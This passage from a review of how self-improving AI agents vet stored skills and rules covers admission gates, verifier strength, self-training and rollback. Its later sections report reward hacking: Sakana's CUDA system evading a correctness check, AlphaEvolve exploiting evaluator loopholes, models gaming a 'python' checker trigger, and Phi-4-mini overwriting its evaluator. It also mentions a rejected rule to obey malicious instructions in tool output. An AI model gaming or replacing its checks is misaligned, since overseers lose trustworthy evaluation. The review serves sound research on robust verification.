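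The gate admitted one text meant as a placebo, which contained general advice about news writing but none of the rules being graded. Haiku passed 9 of 44 questions with it and 1 without it, perhaps because the advice reminded the model of conventions it already knew. Admitting the text was correct by the gate's own standard, since it did help. But a skill that leads to success on only 9 of 44 questions is hardly reliable, so showing that a skill helps can't replace testing whether it works.

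Running both versions of the agent together was essential. In another simulation, the researchers compared new results with a run from before the agent's model had improved. Every test then passed between 65% and 99% of useless skills, because gains from the better model counted as gains from the skill.

### Searching for cases where a rule does harm

An average benefit can hide damage in a minority of cases. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a gate that checks for such cases before storing anything. They call the method falsification-gated self-evolution.

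After a task, a language model proposes a rule with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do, what result to expect, and which program can check that result. The agent then tries the rule temporarily on three sets of cases, comparing its results with and without the rule:

- Eight cases where the rule should help. The average score must rise by at least 3 points.
- Sixteen cases chosen to break it. At most 5% may fail, where a failure means that the score drops or the expected result doesn't appear.
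- Sixteen cases the agent already solves. The average loss must be at most 1 point.

The cases chosen to break the rule include some at the edge of its stated scope, some just outside it, and decoys that look similar but need different behaviour. Some are past tasks, some are altered versions of the original task, and some are written by a language model. The gate uses only cases that a program or another external check can score.

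In one example, an agent learned a rule to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". The rule raised the agent's score by 10.4 points on the cases where it should help. But the agent failed 3 of the 16 difficult cases because it also applied the rule to requests for a second event, a cancellation or a changed reminder. The system then narrowed the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the agent passed all 16 difficult cases, and the gate stored the rule.

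The gate also rejected a rule to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The rule improved several target cases but failed 5 of the 16 difficult ones, some of which contained malicious instructions. No narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad ones.

In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 candidates. Another 101 met the required gain but failed the other tests, so a gate that measured only benefit would have admitted them. Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the gate and measured how many stored rules made the agent worse on held-out tasks.

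| Version of the gate | Harmful rules among those stored |
|---|---|
| Full gate | 3.6% |
| No archive of solved cases | 8.1% |
| No cases where the rule should help | 8.2% |
| Language-model judge instead of program checks | 9.4% |
| No cases chosen to break the rule | 10.6% |

A library of 104 rules would contain about 4 harmful rules at the rate in the first row and about 11 at the rate in the last. This difference hardly showed in overall success on WebArena, where the agent completed 39.8% of tasks with the full gate and 37.4% without the cases chosen to break the rule.

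Passing the gate is weaker evidence than the 5% limit suggests. A rule has to pass all 16 difficult cases, because one failure would be a rate of 6.25%. But a rule that fails 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence would again take 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the gate that uses confidence limits and fresh cases, but the gate in their main experiments uses the raw rates. With either version, the result applies only to the kinds of case that the system generates.

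### Skills that work alone but fail in pairs

All the tests so far examine one candidate at a time. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that this can fail badly. The researchers trained six simple skills for changing strings of digits, three times each on four language models, for a total of 72. Testing each skill by itself would have admitted 70.

Each model then had to apply two skills in one call. For example, shifting 26647378 one place to the left gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328. In all 27 ordered pairs tested, the skills interfered with each other on every model. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%, compared with 88% to 100% when the model applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a new call.

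Each of these skills consisted of 20 trained input vectors added to an otherwise fixed model. They were learned parameters, comparable to skills in a model's weights, rather than text or code, so the result doesn't show that programs in a library like Voyager's would interfere in the same way. A program can pass its output explicitly to the next one, which is closer to the successful two-call condition.

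Written instructions seem to fall in between. In a related experiment on editing records, the researchers also gave the models each skill as a document with worked examples. With the largest model, 17 of 29 pairs came within 10 points of the two-call accuracy, but ten still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered.

Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. A library of 100 skills has 9,900 ordered pairs, and adding one more skill creates 200 new pairs. The paper suggests sending untested pairs to separate calls, so a gate could focus on the combinations the agent needs. Tencent's joint selection step instead chooses skills for their combined effect. Replacing a skill can also require new tests. In two of the models, skills trained to work beside particular partners had median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers swapped in other versions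 of those partners, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement worked well alone.

### What stricter gates cost

The most visible drawback of an admission exam is the extra runs it needs. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated skills that raise the success rate by 10 points and set the exam's length so that it admits 80% of them. Testing a helpful skill took 148 questions on average and testing a useless one took 227, with two attempts per question. If 10 of 100 candidates were helpful, the exam would use about 21,900 questions, 93% of them on useless skills.

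Limiting false admissions across a whole library takes more runs. In a simulated library where 94% of skills had no effect, 35% of the admitted skills were useless when the gate limited errors only within each exam. A library-wide limit reduced this to zero, but the agent had to make 23,702 runs for every helpful skill admitted. That could be worthwhile for a public registry whose skills thousands of agents will use, but it makes little sense for an agent that may use a skill only twice.

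Stricter gates also reject more sound skills. In a simulation of 2,000 exams, separate exams admitted 95% of the helpful skills, but about one in ten admissions was useless. The library-wide limit almost eliminated useless admissions but admitted only 78% of the helpful skills. An agent can often manage without a missing skill, so the stricter limit may be worthwhile where a faulty skill could cause lasting harm. However, Tang and colleagues found that their most conservative settings, which stored few harmful rules, also produced much smaller improvements.

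Fresh test cases may be the hardest requirement to meet. Chettupalli and Dingari reanalysed a benchmark with 18 paired results for each of 87 skills. A single analysis of the complete results certified 21 skills, but their sequential method with library-wide control certified only 2.4 on average. They estimate that the typical helpful skill would need 135 cases under that control. A program can generate endless versions of an arithmetic question or a log file, but not of most real jobs. Reusing the same held-out tasks for every candidate avoids the need for new cases, but the gate may gradually select skills that suit those particular tasks.

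A quick screen can reduce the number of candidates that need the full exam. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the screen removed half of the useless skills and one of the ten helpful ones. The full exam would then need about 11,500 questions instead of 21,900, and the library would gain about seven helpful skills instead of eight.

*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible screen called Anchor. After a task, a language model picks up to five important decisions, labels each good or bad, and writes a lesson from it. Anchor then returns to each decision and compares the probabilities of the agent's possible actions with and without the lesson. It does not carry out any of these actions. To pass, a lesson from a good decision must strengthen the agent's preference for the action it took, while a lesson from a bad decision must make that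 action less likely or lead the agent to prefer another.

Most of the 2,785 lessons examined barely changed the agent's choice, and some pushed it in the wrong direction. With one model, Anchor stored 41% fewer lessons than an unfiltered version and reached 96.3% success on new household tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best competing method. However, Anchor's screen only measures whether a lesson changes the decision it came from, not whether it helps with later tasks. The screen also relies on the model's own labels, so a lesson that reinforces a bad decision can pass if the model labels that decision as good.

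## Does self-improvement require reliable signals from the environment?

Anchor relies on labels from the same model it is meant to improve, and many critics use the same model as the agent they judge. There are two main views on how much an agent can improve this way.

The strong claim is that an agent can't make lasting gains unless something outside it checks its work. A model that could detect its mistakes would usually have avoided them, so a model that grades itself mostly reinforces its existing judgments.

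The weak claim is that a verdict only has to carry information the agent lacked when it made the attempt. The environment can supply this information, but so can other sources. Checking can be easier than solving, as when someone substitutes a proposed solution back into an equation. A second model may know something the first doesn't, and comparing several attempts can reveal that one is odd. If the weak claim is right, an uninformative test in the environment is worth no more than an uninformative critic.

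### Self-correction without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and use the review to answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed on school mathematics, but it fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

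Earlier papers had reported that the same procedure helped. Huang and colleagues found that those papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model retried only its wrong answers and could not change a right one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions this way, but the whole improvement came from the outside information.

But another of their experiments supports the weak claim. When GPT-3.5 answered each mathematics problem nine times and the most common answer counted as final, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.2% without any feedback from outside the model. When copies of the model debated one another, using the same number of answers, accuracy reached only 83.0%.

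These results are a poor guide to current models. Developers have since trained most open reasoning models with rewards from answer checkers and program tests, which probably makes the models better at noticing their own errors. That wouldn't refute the strong claim, because the ability would come partly from outside checks during training. The 2023 experiments also used models with fixed weights and tested one question at a time, so they don't show what happens when an agent stores or trains on its own verdicts.

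### Two checks from the same game engine

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, used a very simple signal from the environment to improve a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote complete video games from short descriptions, and a game engine tried to start each one. The researchers added the games that started without errors to a set of reference games and retrained the model on both. After three rounds, the share of the model's games that started without errors had risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game absent from training.

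The researchers then repeated the first round with a looser check, which opened the game in the same engine but let most errors pass. The loose check accepted 887 of 888 games, while the strict one accepted 73. Training on an equal number of games from each check gave a clean-start rate of 13.6% with the strict check and 8.6% with the loose one, the latter no better than before training.

Both verdicts came from the environment, but only one helped. This fits the weak claim better than the strong one, because the verdicts differed in how much information they gave about the game.

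Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, varying how many of the 1,300 were correct.

| Correct solutions in the training set | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. Even a set that was three-quarters wrong helped a little.

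A further experiment compared the two kinds of error with the training set fixed at 944 solutions. Replacing a quarter of the accepted solutions with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.58 percentage points. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model had attempted each problem 48 times, so enough correct solutions remained to fill the set. If an agent has found only one sound skill for a task and the gate rejects it, the skill library has no other correct version to store.

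False rejections were harmful when the verdict served as a reward instead of a filter. A false rejection by a filter discards one of many good examples, whereas a false rejection used as a reward trains the model to avoid something it did correctly. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning and rejected a quarter of its correct solutions, 60.8% of its training attempts were correct, compared with 69.6% when the verdicts were accurate. False acceptances at the same rate appeared to do less harm, although the difference on new problems was within the margin of error. The filtering result is more relevant to skill libraries because an admission gate works as a filter.

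### How much noise can a verdict contain?

The weak claim needs a measure of how much information a verdict carries. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training, several of which use

J = t − a

where t and a are, as before, the rates at which right and wrong answers pass. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

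To see why J matters, consider a common training method in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are correct. Correct answers earn t on average and wrong ones earn a, so the group average is pt + (1 − p)a. The average advantage of a correct answer is then

t − pt − (1 − p)a = (1 − p)(t − a) = (1 − p)J

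and the same steps give −pJ for a wrong answer. With a perfect detector, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore shrink the lesson by a factor of J without changing its direction, as long as J is above 0. A detector with t = 0.6 and a = 0.4 teaches one fifth as much per attempt as a perfect one. (Many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the lesson but not its direction.)

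Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2 overall. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, which makes J 0, the model learned nothing.

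J does not fully predict how training turns out. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a study of code generation with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors. The greater harm from false acceptances conflicts with the reinforcement-learning result of Zhou and colleagues, so it remains unclear which kind of error does more harm when the verdict is used as a reward.

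A J above 0 means only that the skills a gate admits include a smaller share of faulty ones than the candidates did. A gate with t = 0.3 and a = 0.1 has a J of 0.2, as does one with t = 0.9 and a = 0.7. If half the candidates are sound, 25% of the first gate's library will be faulty, compared with 44% of the second's. OpenSkill's verifier resembles the second gate, with a J of about 0.22, so its verdicts are informative but not enough to keep a library largely free of faulty skills.

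### When training finds the error

The calculation above treats a as constant. As with robot classifiers, though, a rises if the model learns to trigger the detector's consistent mistakes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, which the models initially got right about 20% of the time. In one version, the checker also passed any answer that contained the word "python". Models trained with the unaltered checker ended at 85.6% correct, while those trained with the altered one ended at 0.6%.

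The model had learned to write what looked like a Python program followed by an invented result, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise good answers. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average amount by which answers containing the trigger outscore other answers to the same question when a perfect checker grades them. If a trigger is common at the start and tends to appear in worse answers, rewarding it drives out the behaviour that worked, and training collapses. If it is common and tends to appear in better answers, the model keeps some of its ability but stops improving, because nearly everything it writes now earns the reward. A trigger that is rare and tends to appear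 in bad answers usually fades before the model learns to use it.

The starting error rate can therefore be misleading. In another test, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. The researchers then made it accept near misses on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers it passed. The results got worse, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

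The main weakness of the weak claim, as usually stated, is that a verdict can provide plenty of information about the agent's present behaviour but almost nothing about the behaviour that training on the verdict will produce. The "python" checker's J started close to 1 but had fallen to 0 by the time the model included the word in every answer, because the checker then passed everything.

Consistent false rejections did much less damage in the same experiments. One checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while the other model, OLMo, learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then learned the arithmetic.

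When the researchers used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, models that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the checker on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Gains without outside labels

Majority voting is the clearest test of whether a model can teach itself. The model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains on rewards for matching that answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 12.9% to 40.2%.

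This reward works when the most common answer is right, because every correct answer then earns it and no wrong answer does, so J is 1. It fails when the most common answer is wrong, because no correct answer earns it and some wrong ones do, so J is negative. In both cases, training makes the most common answer more common, so the model becomes more consistent. Accuracy rises when the correct answer was already more common than any single wrong answer.

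High accuracy in the rewards can hide this. In the same study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a question. Three agree on the same wrong number, one is right, and the other 16 are all different and wrong. The vote rewards the three matching answers and gives the other 17 nothing. That is the correct reward for all but the right answer, so 16 of the 20 rewards are accurate. But these rewards can only train the model to give the popular wrong answer more often.

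Improvement on one question can change the majority answer on another, so the initial votes don't strictly limit how much a model can improve. But in the broadest comparison that Gupta and Joshi review, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Another study found that models lost 21.6% of the problems they could previously solve and gained only 0.7%, although their average score stayed level or rose.

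The early gains are also uncertain evidence of improvement, because gains on older tests may partly reflect a model recalling answers it had already seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on another mathematics test when its rewards were completely random, possibly because it had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model.

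Small amounts of outside information prevented much of the damage:

- One system rewarded the majority answer only if a proof checker called Lean confirmed it. Across nine tests this did as well as training on the true answers, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model.
- Buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.
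- A tool-based verifier helped even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. It worked when its verdicts gave some votes more weight than others. Discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.

The third result is a reason for caution with skill libraries, because an admission gate discards every skill it rejects. A weak detector might be more useful for adjusting how often the agent retrieves a skill than for deciding alone whether to store it. The evidence comes from mathematics training, and nobody appears to have tested this in a skill library.

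Results from agents that store skills provide some further evidence against the strong claim, taken literally. Agent Workflow Memory improved on WebArena with a language model as its only judge, and a language-model gate nearly doubled an agent's success on hospital records. But those agents still got information from the environment through real web pages and code results, even though nobody gave them the right answers. The results from FlowEvo and Tencent's held-out replay can't settle the question because both relied on scoring programs that came with the benchmark.

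The strong claim that self-improvement requires reliable signals from the environment therefore fails for a single round of improvement, but it holds up much better over many rounds. Models can improve by answering several times and comparing the results, but in the runs studied so far, these gains ran out and the models began to reinforce their errors.

### Measuring a judge and keeping a way back

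A developer has to find out whether a system's verdicts are good enough. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a platform at the company Uniphore that automatically improves customers' agents. The platform reads records of an agent's failures, writes a change, has a verifier judge it, and can release it without a person's approval.

One proposal lets a platform release a change without a person's approval only if it has measured the verifier's strength and found it adequate, and has kept the old version so that it can undo the change without using the verifier again. Under this rule, the platform may change prompts, tools and skills by itself, but not a model's weights.

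#### How strong was the judge?

Wang and Qi measure strength with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with a reference check and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. They tested a language-model judge on 80 attempts at simulated airline customer service, with four attempts at each of 20 tasks. The reference check compared the airline's final database with the correct one. The judge passed 30 of the 38 successes and rejected 38 of the 42 failures, which gives

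(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 0.70

The four numbers under the root are the judge's passes, the actual successes, the actual failures and the judge's rejections.

Across 80 attempts, the judge's false positive rate was 10% and its false negative rate 21%. All four false positives came from one task and all eight false negatives from two, so these attempts provide much less evidence than 80 independent ones would. Allowing for this, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00, and the false positive rate could be as high as 37%.

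A single score can also hide whether a verifier tends to pass failures or reject successes. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list scored 0.67, almost the same as the judge, but it passed 21% of failures and rejected 12% of successes. If half the candidate skills were sound, about 11% of the skills admitted by the judge would be faulty, compared with 19% for the program. With so few tasks, the difference between the judge and the program could be due to chance.

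#### A gate that returned a constant score

Another gate on the same platform failed without anyone noticing. It used a language model to score the variety of a set of training examples, and a low score would keep the set out of training. The model's instructions were to lower the score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples.

Wang and Qi varied this imbalance while holding everything else fixed. In the configuration in use, the gate returned 0.250 all 40 times, and it gave the same score when they deleted every mention of imbalance from its input. Of 37 configurations of models, prompts and training sets, 9 produced the same score at every level of imbalance. None of these 9 produced an error message, and the gate had seemed to work because it always returned a number.

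All nine used the smallest of three judge models. That model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that it caused the problem, but the two larger models did respond to imbalance on identical inputs. Replacing the vague instruction with a numerical rule fixed the worst of the problem. The rule capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, and the gate's score stayed within that cap in all 30 matched runs. It had never scored that low under the original wording.

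Any developer can copy the test by deleting the property that a gate should measure and checking whether the gate's score changes. The original test took 40 model calls. Developers should repeat it whenever the model or prompt changes, because the same gate worked in some configurations and failed in others.

#### Do weaker verifiers choose worse changes?

Wang and Qi also tested whether using weaker verifiers leads to worse choices of changes. They took eight versions of an airline agent and randomly reversed some of the reference check's verdicts to imitate verifiers of different strengths. They then selected the version that looked best under each verifier. The agent selected using a verifier that carried no information had a success rate 6.7 points lower than the one selected using a perfect verifier.

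The trend went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence either way about whether verifier strength matters. The best choice was only 6.9 points better than the average version, so even choosing at random could not do much worse. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. The errors were also random, so the experiment could not test what happens when an agent learns to exploit a verifier.

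#### What a rollback restores

To test recoverability, the researchers changed the agent's prompt and then restored the original from a saved copy. The agent's results matched those of the unchanged agent to within normal variation, as expected, since the two prompts were identical.

They then hid the original prompt and had a language model write changes to undo the damage. With these changes, the share of tasks on which the agent got the same results as before was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. This is limited evidence about how well such repairs work in general, because the three attempted repairs were very similar and the gate rejected all of them.

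Even a perfect rollback can't reverse what the agent did while a change was in use, such as wrongly cancelling a customer's booking. While three approved changes were in use, 25% of task outcomes differed from those of the original agent, compared with 8% between two runs of the original. The changes therefore altered about 17% of outcomes. Eighteen tasks went from failure to success and 20 went from success to failure, so the average success rate barely moved. A developer watching only the average would have missed these differences.

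The rule may be too generous to skills, which Wang and Qi did not test. The platform can restore a single skill exactly, but the agent may already have written other skills based on the bad version, as with Tencent's Git skills. Undoing those would require restoring the whole library from a copy saved before the mistake, which would also remove every sound skill the agent had added since.

### Environment signals that agents exploited

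A test that runs in the environment can also fail if the agent can interfere with it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics chips. An automatic test checked that each program gave the right output and measured its speed. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code.

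Outside engineers could not reproduce the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues later examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). A new version of their system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the benchmark's tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some programs had appeared 50 to 120 times faster by exploiting flaws in the tasks. The benchmark also tested each program on only one configuration of inputs, so a program could pass without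 working on any other.

Their system includes up to five earlier programs that passed the tests in the prompt for the next attempt, ordered from slowest to fastest. These programs are in effect a small skill library, and one that cheats on speed would be listed last, as the best example to follow.

Lange and colleagues responded with a benchmark that uses more varied inputs and several ways of measuring speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for the same kind of program, reports that agents still found ways to make their code appear faster than it was, so its developers built a more secure test environment.

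Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and revise programs that search for mathematical objects, and an evaluation program scores what they find. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluation instead of solving the problem.

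One source of loopholes was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never goes below zero, and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero only between those points passes, even though the result at each point is correct, and it may score better than any valid curve could.

But AlphaEvolve also made progress, improving on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matching it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One reason is that the search produces a definite object, which mathematicians can examine separately from the score that led to it. For one construction in three dimensions, other AI systems wrote a proof and converted it into a form that Lean could check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard to convert,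 so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, likewise recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data after the search ends. The search can't adapt to a test whose results it never receives. Developers of a skill library could take the same precaution by reserving some checks for a final audit and never returning the results to the agent.

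### Four properties of a useful check

"Reliable" covers several properties that these cases show to be separate.

| Property | Question for the developer | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the verdict correctly report what the check tests? | The gate that always returned 0.250 |
| Independence | Does the check avoid repeating the agent's mistakes? | Majority votes that reward a common wrong answer |
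| Coverage | Does passing the check amount to achieving the goal? | Graphics programs tested on one input configuration |
| Protection | Is the check out of the agent's reach? | The evaluation flaw that Sakana's system used |

An environment signal doesn't always have all four properties, though people sometimes treat it as if it does. It is usually independent, since a database lookup isn't subject to a language model's misconceptions, and it is often accurate. Its coverage depends on who designed the test, and its protection depends on how the developer set up the system. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction when it advises that the scoring of AI evaluations should both capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming.

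Independence has no value by itself. A coin flip is completely independent of the agent, but its J is 0.

A success detector can be accurate and still check only part of the goal. The strict check in the video-game experiment was very accurate about whether a game started, which is only part of what makes a game good. Zhou and colleagues also had a separate judge count the games that both started and matched their descriptions. That number rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, so the narrow check helped with the wider goal. But the number that started rose faster, from 8.8 to 42.2 per 100, which suggests that the share of working games that matched their descriptions fell from more than half to about a third. Voyager's inventory has the same limitation, because it accurately lists what the agent owns without showing which program obtained it.

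Even with formal proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because Lean can guarantee only that the proof establishes that statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Ordinary software tests leave more unchecked. In another study they cite, an automated attacker tried tasks from a widely used benchmark and, on 28.5% of them, found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

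Protecting the evaluator matters more as the agent gets more freedom. In one experiment in the same review, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Even a perfectly accurate test with full coverage would not have helped, because the model had replaced the evaluator. In another study, securing the programs that grade agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the rate of real success.

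A language-model critic can also do better than an environment signal on some of these properties. If the critic runs in a separate session that the agent can't alter, it may be better protected than a test script in the agent's working folder. It may also assess parts of the goal that no program can check, such as whether a game matches its description. Its usual weaknesses are accuracy and independence, so critics and program checks tend to fail in different ways. Requiring a skill to pass both would catch faults that either would miss alone, but it would also reject more sound skills.

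Researchers don't yet know how often a skill library needs the more trustworthy check. In the arithmetic experiments, models needed it on 10% to 50% of steps, but they were training directly on the verdicts. An agent with fixed weights that only stores the skills that pass is under much less pressure to exploit its judge, so it might need the check less often. The available studies can't confirm this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of the long, tool-using tasks for which agents build skill libraries.
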